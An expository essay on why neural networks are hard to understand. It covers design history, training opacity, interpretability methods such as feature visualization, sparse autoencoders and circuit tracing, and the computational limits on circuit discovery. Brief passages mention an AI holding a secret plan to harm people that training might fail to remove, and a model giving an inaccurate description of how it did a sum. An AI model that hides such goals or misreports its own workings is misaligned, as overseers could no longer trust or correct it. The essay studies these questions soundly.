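More than one algorithm can do even the earlier task of telling whether exactly one of two switches is on (exclusive-or). Both of the following networks do it with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output neuron. Each neuron fires (outputs 1) if its total reaches a threshold and otherwise outputs 0.

In Network A, h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, and h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5. The output neuron fires if h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5. In Network B, h₁ fires if x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5, and h₂ fires if x₂ − x₁ is at least 0.5. The output neuron fires if h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.5.

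| Switches (x₁, x₂) | Network A: h₁, h₂ | Network A: output | Network B: h₁, h₂ | Network B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output in every row but compute it differently. Network A counts the switches that are on. Its hidden neurons detect "at least one" and "both", and they can't distinguish the left switch from the right. Network B compares the two switches, using hidden neurons that detect "left without right" and "right without left".

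The difference matters when something unusual happens. If both switches stick partway and each input is 0.6, Network A's total is 1.2, so h₁ fires, h₂ doesn't, and the output is 1. Network B outputs 0 because its inputs are equal. If h₂ breaks and never fires, Network A gives the wrong output when both switches are on, while Network B gives the wrong output when only the right one is on. Someone who had tested only the four normal cases could not have predicted these results.

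Suppose an engineer builds Network A by hand and writes "at least one on" beside h₁ and "both on" beside h₂. Another team trains a network from random weights and happens to get the same weights and thresholds. (Gradient descent can't train hard thresholds directly, because their slope is zero almost everywhere, so the team would train with smooth curves and swap in the thresholds at the end.) The two networks will give the same outputs for any input, including the same errors. The only difference is that the engineer's copy comes with notes on what h₁ and h₂ do.

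This partly supports the design-history argument. Someone who reads the notes learns in seconds what h₂ is for, while the other team has to work it out. The engineer has maker's knowledge of the algorithm, but the team has maker's knowledge only of the training. The notes save a few minutes here because the network has only six weights and three thresholds, but they might save decades for a network with billions of weights.

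But the trained copy is no harder to work out than the designed one would be without its notes. A person can recover the counting algorithm by hand from the nine numbers, even though nobody chose them. So training doesn't by itself make a network permanently opaque. The example can't show whether training tends to produce structures that are harder to work out than the ones people design, because both copies have the same structure.

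Working out a network's algorithm from its weights may also give more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or perfectly. The network was small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively. They first looked for circuits that could do the task alone, and found many that did it without error. They could also read each circuit's neurons as logic gates in several consistent ways. Next, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose states matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then comparing the results. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

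A designer's notes would show which algorithm the designer had in mind, but they would not make the other reading false if the network's interior fitted it equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, and also consider stricter tests that might rule out more explanations. Their network is tiny but has more neurons than exclusive-or requires, which may be why several explanations fit it. Networks A and B have no spare neurons and are easy to tell apart.

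### Which properties are to blame

Networks differ from gearboxes in many ways besides their history, and any of these differences might make them opaque. Stein and Raidl credit Søgaard (2023) with an earlier attempt to explain training opacity, and Søgaard also tried to explain inference opacity. He considered five properties that people have blamed and tested each by adding it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) or a small Naive Bayes classifier (which adds up separate pieces of evidence for and against an answer). If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity.

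| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a great many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It works with graded values, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output isn't simply proportional to its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its inner parts have no fixed meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order can't affect the result |

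Continuity alone can't make a system hard to understand, because a small Naive Bayes classifier is continuous and people can follow one. Nonlinearity isn't enough either. Many networks use neurons that change their behaviour at a threshold, but so do simple tax systems. On instrumentality, Søgaard points out that scientists often combine several variables into one. A hidden neuron that mixes two inputs is no more mysterious than mass, which is volume multiplied by density.

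In Søgaard's view, incremental training makes even a network with two parameters training-opaque. Training adjusts each parameter over thousands or millions of examples, the result can depend on their order, and developers often don't keep that order. A Naive Bayes classifier instead gets each parameter from an overall statistic that a person can recompute, such as how often "excellent" occurs in favourable film reviews. This is true even of a classifier with a billion parameters, so size doesn't produce training opacity.

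Søgaard separates inference opacity from training history with an argument much like the case of the two copies. Suppose training gives a network certain weights. There is a tiny but nonzero probability that a random draw of starting weights would have produced the same ones before the network had seen any data. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, so the training history can't be what makes the trained one hard to interpret.

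If Søgaard is right, the design-history argument holds for training opacity but not for inference opacity, which comes from size. His case for size is weaker than his case for incrementality, though. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints needs only about twenty questions to reach any one of them, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Nobody could take in the whole tree, but anyone could explain why it turned down a particular applicant by reading out the twenty questions. Søgaard could still call the tree opaque despite such individual explanations, because his definition of inference opacity concerns why a model gives its outputs "in general".

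His film-review example is stronger. If a classifier adds up evidence from every word, we can explain its verdict on a short review by setting eight positive words against four negative ones. In a long enough review, more words contribute than anyone can keep in mind. This suggests that the number of parts that affect a single answer matters more than the total number of parts. How the system was made then becomes relevant again, because engineers usually try to keep the number of interacting parts small so that they can follow their own work, and nothing in ordinary training favors keeping it small.

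### Complete records of a training run

A company that kept the code, the data, the order of the data and the random starting weights could replay the entire training run. Stein and Raidl argue that its researchers would still face what they call learning opacity, which is broader than training opacity. It means not understanding how the weights change during training, including why some runs settle quickly and others never do.

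A training log would contain a reason of a kind for each change, such as that a certain weight rose by a certain amount because the rise reduced the loss on a certain example. But the reason would be the same for every change, so no one could learn from the log what the weight does in the finished network. The log would also be enormous, because training a network with a million weights on a million batches involves up to a trillion individual adjustments.

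Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature. The most familiar is sensitivity to starting conditions, which they illustrate with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for population growth. If one generation's size is x, the next generation's size is rx(1 − x). When r = 4, a starting size of 0.51 leads to a tenth generation of about 0.53, while a starting size of 0.52 leads to one of about 0.996.

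Stein and Raidl's evidence that networks behave like this comes from comparing ways to draw the starting weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010) compared methods that drew weights from the same family of distributions with different settings, and for one type of neuron the test error differed by up to 12%. Kaiming He and colleagues (2015) trained a network that settled with one method but not with another. Stein and Raidl concede that it is arguable whether changing the settings of the whole distribution counts as a small change. A tiny change to a single weight would match the logistic map more closely.

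The update formula shows feedback between weights. The slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others, just as the sign of v decided whether w went up or down. Every change also alters the slopes for the next step, so researchers can't study one weight's path separately from the rest. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, where the number of prey limits how many hunts succeed and the hunts change the number of prey.

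What a network learns also depends on its training data and the order in which the data are presented. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network on simple shapes such as squares and circles, then on more varied rectangles and ellipses. Its performance on new images depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and this flipped the trained network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

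A meteorologist can't measure the atmosphere exactly, so a bad forecast may come from a wrong model or from slightly wrong data, and it's hard to tell which. An AI researcher has the exact starting state and the true equations for a training run but, according to Stein and Raidl, can't anticipate even roughly what a choice will do without running the training. They call this ability pragmatic understanding, and it demands more than being able to build a network that works. AI researchers' full access gives them an advantage over meteorologists, but they still have to experiment.

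Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because networks learn by means of these features and removing them would change how networks learn. This is a good reason to think the features will stay, but a weaker one to think people will never understand them. For example, Glorot and Bengio found that some starting weights put many neurons on the flat part of their response curve, where the slope is close to zero, so the formula hardly changes the weights and learning stalls. Training remained as sensitive as before, but researchers now knew one cause of the problem. Stein and Raidl suggest that coarser descriptions of training, which ignore individual weights, might help.

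They also deny that learning opacity results from cognitive limitations. This is hard to reconcile with their account of pragmatic understanding, which depends on what a scientist can foresee without doing the exact calculation. A being that could do a trillion adjustments in its head would not find learning opaque.

### Explaining a network by its recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that such a network is far easier to understand through its architecture, objective and learning rule than through its trained weights. They conjecture that the same is true of brains, whose rules for development and learning may be much simpler than the wiring those rules produce.

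A hundred lines of code at 80 characters each come to 8,000 characters, whereas a million weights written to five digits each come to five million. Not all of those digits matter, since networks often work nearly as well after researchers remove many of their connections. But much of what a trained network contains must have come from outside the code, and according to Lillicrap and Kording, most of it came from the world, through the training data. Turing had noticed that a teacher can convey little through rewards and punishments alone, since the number given limits how much information the learner receives.

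Whether anyone can summarise what a network learned from the world depends on the subject. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. A complete strategy for tic-tac-toe fits on a page, so a network that had learned the game perfectly might have a short description. Go players have many proverbs, but nobody has written a page of rules that would let someone play as well as a strong Go program. If no such page is possible, a network's skill at Go has no short explanation, and it wouldn't have one even if a person had chosen every weight, because the opacity would come from the game. This is a serious problem for the design-history argument, which attributes the opacity to how people made the network.

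A scientist who wants to know how a machine can learn to recognise objects at all will get more from the recipe's hundred lines than from a printout of the weights. But Stein and Raidl's examples show that a short recipe can have consequences that the people who wrote it can't anticipate.

The training code is a poor answer to questions about a particular network. The same code, run from different starting weights, gave the two-neuron chain positive weights in one case and negative weights in the other. Similarly, code for learning exclusive-or might produce a network that counts or one that compares, and reading the code won't show which of them will output 1 when both switches stick at 0.6. The hundred lines also wouldn't explain why a bank's network refused someone a loan, because the same lines, run on another bank's records, could have produced a network that approved it.

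## What full access to a network's interior has revealed

The training code isn't enough to explain how a particular network works, but anyone with a copy of the network can examine everything inside it, which nobody can do with a living brain. This access is the best reason to think that networks are easier to understand than brains, provided that people can turn what they see into explanations.

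### What a neuroscientist can't do

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, lists ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He says he knows little about neuroscience, but his main points are about access, and neuroscientists would probably agree with most of them.

Neuroscientists can record from only some of a brain's neurons, with limited choice over which ones, while the animal responds to a limited number of images or sounds. Olah can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise and the neurons don't tire. If he forgets to measure something, he can return to the same neurons, which won't have changed.

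He also has the strength of every connection. Nora Belrose, another interpretability researcher, contrasts this access with neuroscience in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of them. Scanners outside the skull pick up only coarse traces of neurons firing, such as blood flow. Belrose notes that biologists had recently mapped the connections in a fruit fly's brain. But a map that shows only which neurons connect doesn't show how strongly or in which direction one neuron affects another. A chain of two artificial neurons with weights 0.84 and 1.20 copies its input, while a chain with the same wiring diagram but weights 0.84 and −1.20 reverses the input's sign.

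Engineers can also reduce the number of distinct neurons to study by forcing many neurons to share the same weights. For example, an image network may need to detect a vertical edge anywhere in a picture. If engineers place one edge detector at every point of a 100-by-100 grid, they get 10,000 neurons but only one set of weights to understand. Olah says that this technique, called weight-tying, often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers of an image network by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, have about 1,000 distinct ones by a generous count, few enough for people to study every one. A large language model has far more, even after its engineers share weights wherever they can.

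Full access also helps researchers work out what a neuron detects, which recordings alone can't show. A neuron that fires at photographs of dogs may detect dog heads, ears, fur that parts in a certain way, or something that merely tends to appear near dogs. In a method called feature visualization, researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it to make the neuron fire more. The method uses the same slopes as training but changes the input instead of the weights. Suppose a neuron gives one pixel a weight of 2 and another a weight of −1. With both pixels at 0.5, its total is 0.5. A step of one tenth along the slopes changes the pixels to 0.7 and 0.4, which raises the total to 1.0. After many such steps on a full-sized image, a dog's head with eyes and ears in the right places suggests a detector for whole heads, while a lone eye suggests an eye detector. The image shows what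 made the neuron fire more, but it also reflects the constraints that researchers usually add to keep it from looking like noise.

Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training a network to predict a real neuron's responses and then optimizing images for the network. Olah doubts that this establishes causes as firmly, because part of an image might excite the network without affecting the real neuron.

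Neuroscientists can switch some living neurons on or off with light, but researchers can set any neuron in an artificial network to any value, or edit a single weight. Olah gives several examples. Bau and colleagues (2018) switched off certain neurons in an image generator, which removed trees and windows from its pictures. Hilton and colleagues (2020) made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a large piece of a network from scratch and spliced it into the model. This last experiment comes close to meeting Vico's test for knowledge of physical things, which was whether people could make something similar.

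Finally, researchers in different places can study the same network. Two neuroscientists who study the same species work on different brains, and each loses access to a neuron when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Olah and his collaborators all know that the InceptionV1 neuron they label 4c:447 detects cars. He describes thousands of such neurons as "footholds" from which anyone can explore further.

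Most of these advantages come from running networks on digital computers and don't depend on people having made the networks. If biologists could copy every relevant detail of a fly's brain into an accurate simulation, they could record, edit and repeat it as freely as Olah does with a network, though nobody designed the fly. To study InceptionV1, Olah needed a copy of it, but he didn't need to have built it. Anyone who downloads a network's weights can see everything in them that the company's engineers can. So what they learn from the weights isn't maker's knowledge in Floridi's sense, which people get from acting on a thing without having to examine it. Weight-tying is the exception, because engineers decided on it in advance.

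Brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks in some ways. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that brains use more energy on computations that run long or spread widely, which favours keeping each computation in a small area. Ordinary training does not similarly penalise spreading a computation across a whole artificial network. Regions of the brain also specialise to some extent, so knowing roughly what a region does helps a scientist work out what its neurons do.

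According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), neuroscientists found that the responses of individual neurons often don't explain how a system computes, and that they also had to study behaviour, wiring and the joint activity of whole populations of neurons. Perfect recordings of individual artificial neurons could likewise fail to explain how a network computes.

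### The quarrel over "white boxes"

Belrose drew a bolder conclusion from the same access. In arguing against a pause in AI development, she said that people can shape an AI's behaviour more reliably than a child's. She called brains black boxes and neural networks white boxes, because people can read and change anything inside a network, as they can with any computer program, "at essentially no cost". She and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, repeated the argument later in 2023 in an essay called *AI is easy to control*.

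Her main example was backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes used in training. Without access to the interior, an engineer would have to find each slope by nudging one weight, running the network again and seeing how the error changed. A network with a million weights would need about a million runs for a single training step. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus, and it gets all million slopes with about as much computation as a few runs. Parents and teachers have no comparable procedure and use examples, rewards and punishments, which may have the opposite of the intended effect.

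Critics found it absurd to say that a model could be analysed "at essentially no cost". They compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and noted that researchers spend months working out what small parts of one do. A software engineer given a terabyte of compiled code could read every bit and step through every instruction, but would probably still call it a black box.

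Pope answered that the white-box argument concerned optimization and had almost nothing to do with interpretability research. He thought it would hold even if the people running the optimizer had no idea how the system worked. This makes the argument much easier to defend, but it also means that the argument isn't about opacity. People can often control what they don't understand, as with the machine that adds sugar to Bob's coffee until he stops grimacing. They can also understand what they can't control, as when they learn how a sundial carved into a cliff tells the time.

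Belrose thought access would make training very hard to fool. She argued that if an AI had a secret plan to harm people, training would almost certainly make the plan less likely, since plotting doesn't help the AI earn good ratings and gradient descent favours simple solutions. But the slopes depend only on how the network does on its training examples. Suppose a neuron's total is negative on every example, so it always outputs zero. A tiny change to its weights doesn't change its output or the error, so the slopes for those weights are zero and training leaves them alone, unless the engineers have added a penalty on large weights, as many do. An unfamiliar input could still make the neuron fire. Belrose may be right that training tends not to produce elaborate unused machinery, but to show this she would need evidence about what networks learn, beyond access to their interiors.

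Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had argued with Belrose about the two terms and proposed dropping them. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he offered two statements he hoped everyone could accept. The first is that people can view every weight and activation in a language model and run gradient descent on it, which they can't do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, he wrote, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why fairly quickly. Byrnes noted that some other artifacts are also hard to explain, since plant breeders may not know why a new cabbage has oddly coloured stalks, and nobody knows why some effective drugs work.

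Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, doubted that it would take decades. Based on the results so far, he guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than ten years.

The online essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* defends the term "black box" by making it relative. It argues that models are black boxes to us but not to the training algorithm, which can "see" every computation and intervene on it. Making the term relative is sensible, but the algorithm calculates slopes and contains no knowledge that could serve as an explanation. The essay also compares looking inside a model to watching a computation on encrypted data without the key. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because good encryption leaves no patterns for an observer to find, and Olah's group had already found thousands of neurons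 it could interpret.

### A sum on a clock face

For one small task, researchers have recovered an entire algorithm that nobody had put into the network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network, built like a language model, which they had trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two, but with 113 hours instead of twelve.

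A person would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network had instead learned to place the numbers around circles and combine their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so nine is at 270° and five is at 150°. Together they make 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is the position of two. The network couldn't simply add the angles, because it represented each number by the sine and cosine of its angle. But it could multiply those values and combine them with a rule from school trigonometry:

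cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

It then scored each possible answer c by the cosine of the gap between c and the true sum. The score peaks at 1 when the gap is zero.

One circle isn't very reliable, since three o'clock is only 30° from two o'clock and scores 0.87. The network therefore used several circles, on which the numbers go around at different speeds. On a second circle, where each hour is 150°, three o'clock scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives two o'clock a total of 2 and three o'clock a total of 0, and no other wrong answer totals more than 1.

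Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric patterns in both the weights and the activity of the neurons. They tested their explanation by removing frequencies (the speeds of the circles) from the computation. Removing the ones their explanation relied on ruined the network's performance, while removing the others didn't. A few lines of trigonometry account for how the network does all 12,769 possible sums.

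The researchers also partly explained how the network developed. At first it did well only on the sums in its training data, and much later it seemed to suddenly become good at the rest. They found that the trigonometric method had been growing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that training later removed those answers. Their work therefore reduced the network's training opacity as well as its inference opacity.

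Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the explanation didn't cover every network that learns this task. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different method from the same training data, one that averages the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying. Some networks used both methods side by side. An explanation of one network therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even one that learned the same task from the same examples.

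Still, the result counts against the strongest form of the design-history argument. Nobody chose this algorithm or wrote down reasons for it, and people worked it out anyway. However, it helped a great deal that the network was tiny and that mathematicians had understood its method for centuries.

### Tracing a commercial model

To study a large language model, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for one thing, such as Texas or a rhyme. They can't usually study the neurons one at a time, because most neurons take part in many unrelated jobs. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

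Suppose that concept A makes the first of two neurons fire at 1, concept B makes the second fire at 1, and concept C makes both fire at 0.7. If a researcher sees both neurons at 0.7, the text may involve C, or it may involve A and B at 0.7 each. Even a perfect recording of the neurons can't settle which. A sparse autoencoder will represent this as C, because that takes one feature instead of two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sparse autoencoders to show that nobody interprets a network without a theory. Anyone who uses one assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they add up in a simple way.

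In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, built from features, and graphed how these features influenced one another in producing a particular answer. They then changed the features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

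When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had apparently worked out the state first and then the capital, rather than relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In another case, the model had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the new line, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, it ended the line with "habit" instead. They had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. Whether a model plans ahead is the kind of question Zakai asked about chess engines, and a developer who knew only that training had scored one word at a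 time could easily have got the answer wrong.

The model's own account of its methods was less useful. To add 36 and 59, it ran one process that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

Lindsey and colleagues had a complete record of the model's weights and activity, but they said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they described in detail were successes, and even there they thought they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model also differs from the original, so a graph can contain steps that the original doesn't take, which makes experiments on the original especially important. Still, these results make Byrnes's pessimism about "apple" and "banana" look too general,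 because researchers can now answer some questions of that kind about a model that people used every day.

### What this research has to assume

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because researchers study artificial, mathematical objects by observing, guessing and experimenting, as naturalists do, rather than by proving theorems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that almost no information is missing at Marr's level of implementation, which covers the mechanism that carries out a computation. But researchers still have to propose the features that explain a network's behaviour and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

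This approach makes sense only if networks contain something to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis is that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which people can extract and understand. They argue that a network that does well on new examples must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and that the internal structure that captures this regularity is the explanation. They accept that a network may instead have memorised some answers or relied on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. In those cases its structure would still explain what it does, but wouldn't be much of a theory.

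They also define when such an explanation is correct. It must predict the network's outputs, and its intermediate steps must match the network's activity layer by layer, which they call explanatory faithfulness. The two hand-built networks for telling whether exactly one switch is on show the difference between matching outputs and matching steps. "It counts the switches" predicts the right output for both networks, but it also predicts that both hidden neurons will fire when both switches are on. Both fire in Network A and neither fires in Network B, so the explanation is faithful to A but false of B.

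Their test for whether a pattern of activity represents a thing, which they take from Harding (2023), is similarly strict. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the network get the thing wrong. A pattern that merely appeared whenever Texas came up would fail this test. The Texas features meet the third condition because the researchers could make the model treat Dallas as a Californian city.

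Full access to a network's interior doesn't guarantee that people can understand what it represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those humans understand. People could learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort or a good explanation, but there may be others, which they call alien concepts, that no one could ever translate into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it.

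The strong form amounts to denying that such systems are essentially opaque to humans in Humphreys's sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave the class of complexity for others to define. Until someone does, nobody can test the strong form, because its defenders could say that any incomprehensible network falls outside the class. The successes so far don't help much either, because they uncovered things people already knew, such as the trigonometry behind clock arithmetic and the capital of Texas. A better test would be to take a network that does something no person can explain, such as playing Go at the highest level, and see whether researchers can extract a concept from it that improves human play.

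Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that if even the weak form is false, the field faces obstacles it can't overcome. That seems too pessimistic, because Olah's car detector would still detect cars even if most of the surrounding network turned out to be incomprehensible, and someone could still use it to investigate why the network had missed a car. But their warning applies to anyone who hopes to vouch for a whole system. For example, an explanation that covers 99% of a bank's 50,000 loan decisions leaves 500 applicants without an explanation.

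People also have to decide how precise an explanation should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision is itself a choice. Anthropic's figure of a quarter depends on such a choice, because it counts the prompts on which the researchers themselves felt they had learned something.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a single ideal explanation for others to aim at. The experiment by Méloux and colleagues, in which two algorithms perfectly matched the interior of one small exclusive-or network, makes this hard to accept. The weights and the input fix every number in a network, so there is only one account of its arithmetic, but people can interpret those numbers in more than one way. For example, two readings of the first hidden neuron in Network A fit every case. The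 neuron fires when at least one input is 1, so it is an "or" gate if firing and an input of 1 both mean "true", and an "and" gate if they both mean "false".

Someone repairing the network can ignore that kind of disagreement, because both readings predict the same outputs if the neuron breaks. The disagreement is more serious when two explanations describe different algorithms, as in the experiment, because they might lead a person to expect different behaviour outside the tested cases. Exclusive-or has only four ordinary inputs, which limits how well a test can separate rival explanations. A language model can receive vastly more inputs, each of which could prove an explanation wrong, but it also has many more parts that could match a false explanation. A neuroscientist who can't decide between two theories of a brain circuit might blame missing data, but Méloux and colleagues could not,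 because they had access to their whole network.

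## What size and computation put out of reach

Even people who call neural networks opaque usually grant that someone could understand them "in principle". This can mean three different things: tracing every step from input to output, predicting what a system will do without running it, or explaining why it does what it does in an account short enough for a person to keep in mind.

Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. The double pendulum was a case of explanation without prediction. A sailor with a tide table, by contrast, can predict high water in every port it lists without being able to explain the tides.

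### Reading a trillion weights

Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists 1.05 trillion weights for its language model Mistral Large 4, which uses 52 billion of them at a time. Reading one weight a second without stopping, a person would need about 33,000 years to read them all and about 1,650 years to read 52 billion.

Tracing the model's computation by hand would take longer than reading its weights. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it does roughly one multiplication with every weight in use. Mistral charges about a tenth of a cent to generate a reply of 500 tokens. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 1,650 years for each token and more than 800,000 years for the whole reply.

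No person can trace a large model by hand, though a computer can do it easily. The model is therefore essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to anyone who has to know each step. If the world's eight billion people each read about 131 of the weights, at one per second, they would finish in a little over two minutes. None of them would understand the model afterwards, because what it does depends on how the weights work together.

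Greif gives another reason why people learn so little from the individual steps. All computer models use the same few operations, so a multiplication in a weather simulation looks the same as one in a loan system. A painter may choose a brushstroke because it resembles part of the scene, but a multiplication doesn't resemble rain. People have to look at a higher level to find what the steps represent.

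A large system is hard to explain only if its parts don't follow a pattern that people can find, so size alone doesn't produce the inference opacity that Søgaard attributed to it. One sentence could describe all 1.05 trillion weights if each were 0.5, even though they would still take 33,000 years to read.

### Questions with no general method

Some questions about programs have no general solution, however much time and computing power people have. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953 for questions about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

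No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print "attack". If one could, an engineer could use it to find out whether any given program ever stops. The engineer would suppress the program's own output, make it print "attack" just before stopping, and run the checker on the modified program. The checker would return yes exactly when the original program stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

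Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a fixed network with inputs of limited length, because such a network always stops after a fixed amount of arithmetic and has only finitely many possible inputs. Trying every input would settle any question about its outputs. This takes a moment for an exclusive-or network, which has four possible inputs. But there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it has 10⁵,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. Questions about its outputs are decidable, meaning that a method exists that would eventually answer them, but there are too many inputs for anyone ever to try them all.

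The theorem would apply to a model that ran in a loop with unlimited memory, though no real machine has that. Even then, people could still understand particular programs, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. It also applies both to programs that people write and to those that training produces, so it gives no reason to think that networks are harder to understand than other software.

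### Finding a circuit among 300 neurons

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and whether any method takes less work than trying every possibility. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied it to the search for circuits in plain layered networks, which are components of most language models.

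They call a problem feasible if the work of solving it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If the work grows with the square, for instance, doubling the network quadruples it. For the problems they call intractable, every known method that always works can take exponentially longer as the network grows, so adding a single neuron may double the work.

One such problem is finding a small group of neurons that gives the network's answer to a particular input when all the others are switched off. A network of 300 neurons, about as many as a roundworm has, contains roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible groups. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to try them all.

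A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways to order 300 names, but a computer can alphabetise them in an instant because it doesn't have to try each one. Adolfi and colleagues came as close as anyone currently can to proving that the circuit problem has no such shortcut. They showed that it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and decades of research have found none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

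Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem. If someone names a group of neurons, a researcher can switch off the rest, run the network on the input and see whether the answer stays the same. A designer who had noted which neurons do which job could name the group, so nobody would have to search for it. This supports the design-history argument more firmly than the tiny exclusive-or networks did, since in the worst case a designer's notes might save more work than any computer could do.

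The notes are less useful if the group has to give the right answer for every possible input. Checking the group may then mean trying every input, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. This difference in difficulty helps explain why a circuit can seem to account for a network's behaviour on test examples and then fail on others.

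Their results for a known input, or a known set of inputs, include the following:

| What the researcher wants to find | Result |
|---|---|
| A small group of neurons that gives the network's answer on its own | Intractable |
| A small group whose removal changes the answer | Intractable |
| A small group whose activity, copied from one input's run into others, carries the first input's answer with it | Intractable |
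| A small group that overlaps every group able to give the answer on its own | Intractable |
| A group of any size that gives the answer on its own, plus one neuron it can't do without | Feasible |
| Neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another | Feasible |
| Whether the answer survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set | Feasible if the chosen set is small |

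Building networks with fewer layers doesn't remove the difficulty. Settling for a group nearly as small as the smallest one doesn't remove it either, because Adolfi and colleagues prove that several standard kinds of approximation are also intractable.

But a researcher can quickly find a group of neurons that gives the answer if the group doesn't have to be small. Starting with all 300 neurons on, the researcher can switch off one at a time, in any order, until the answer changes. The group that was on just before the change can give the original answer, but not without the neuron that was switched off next. This takes at most 300 runs, as long as the network gives a different answer with every neuron off. However, the group may include many neurons that do nothing useful.

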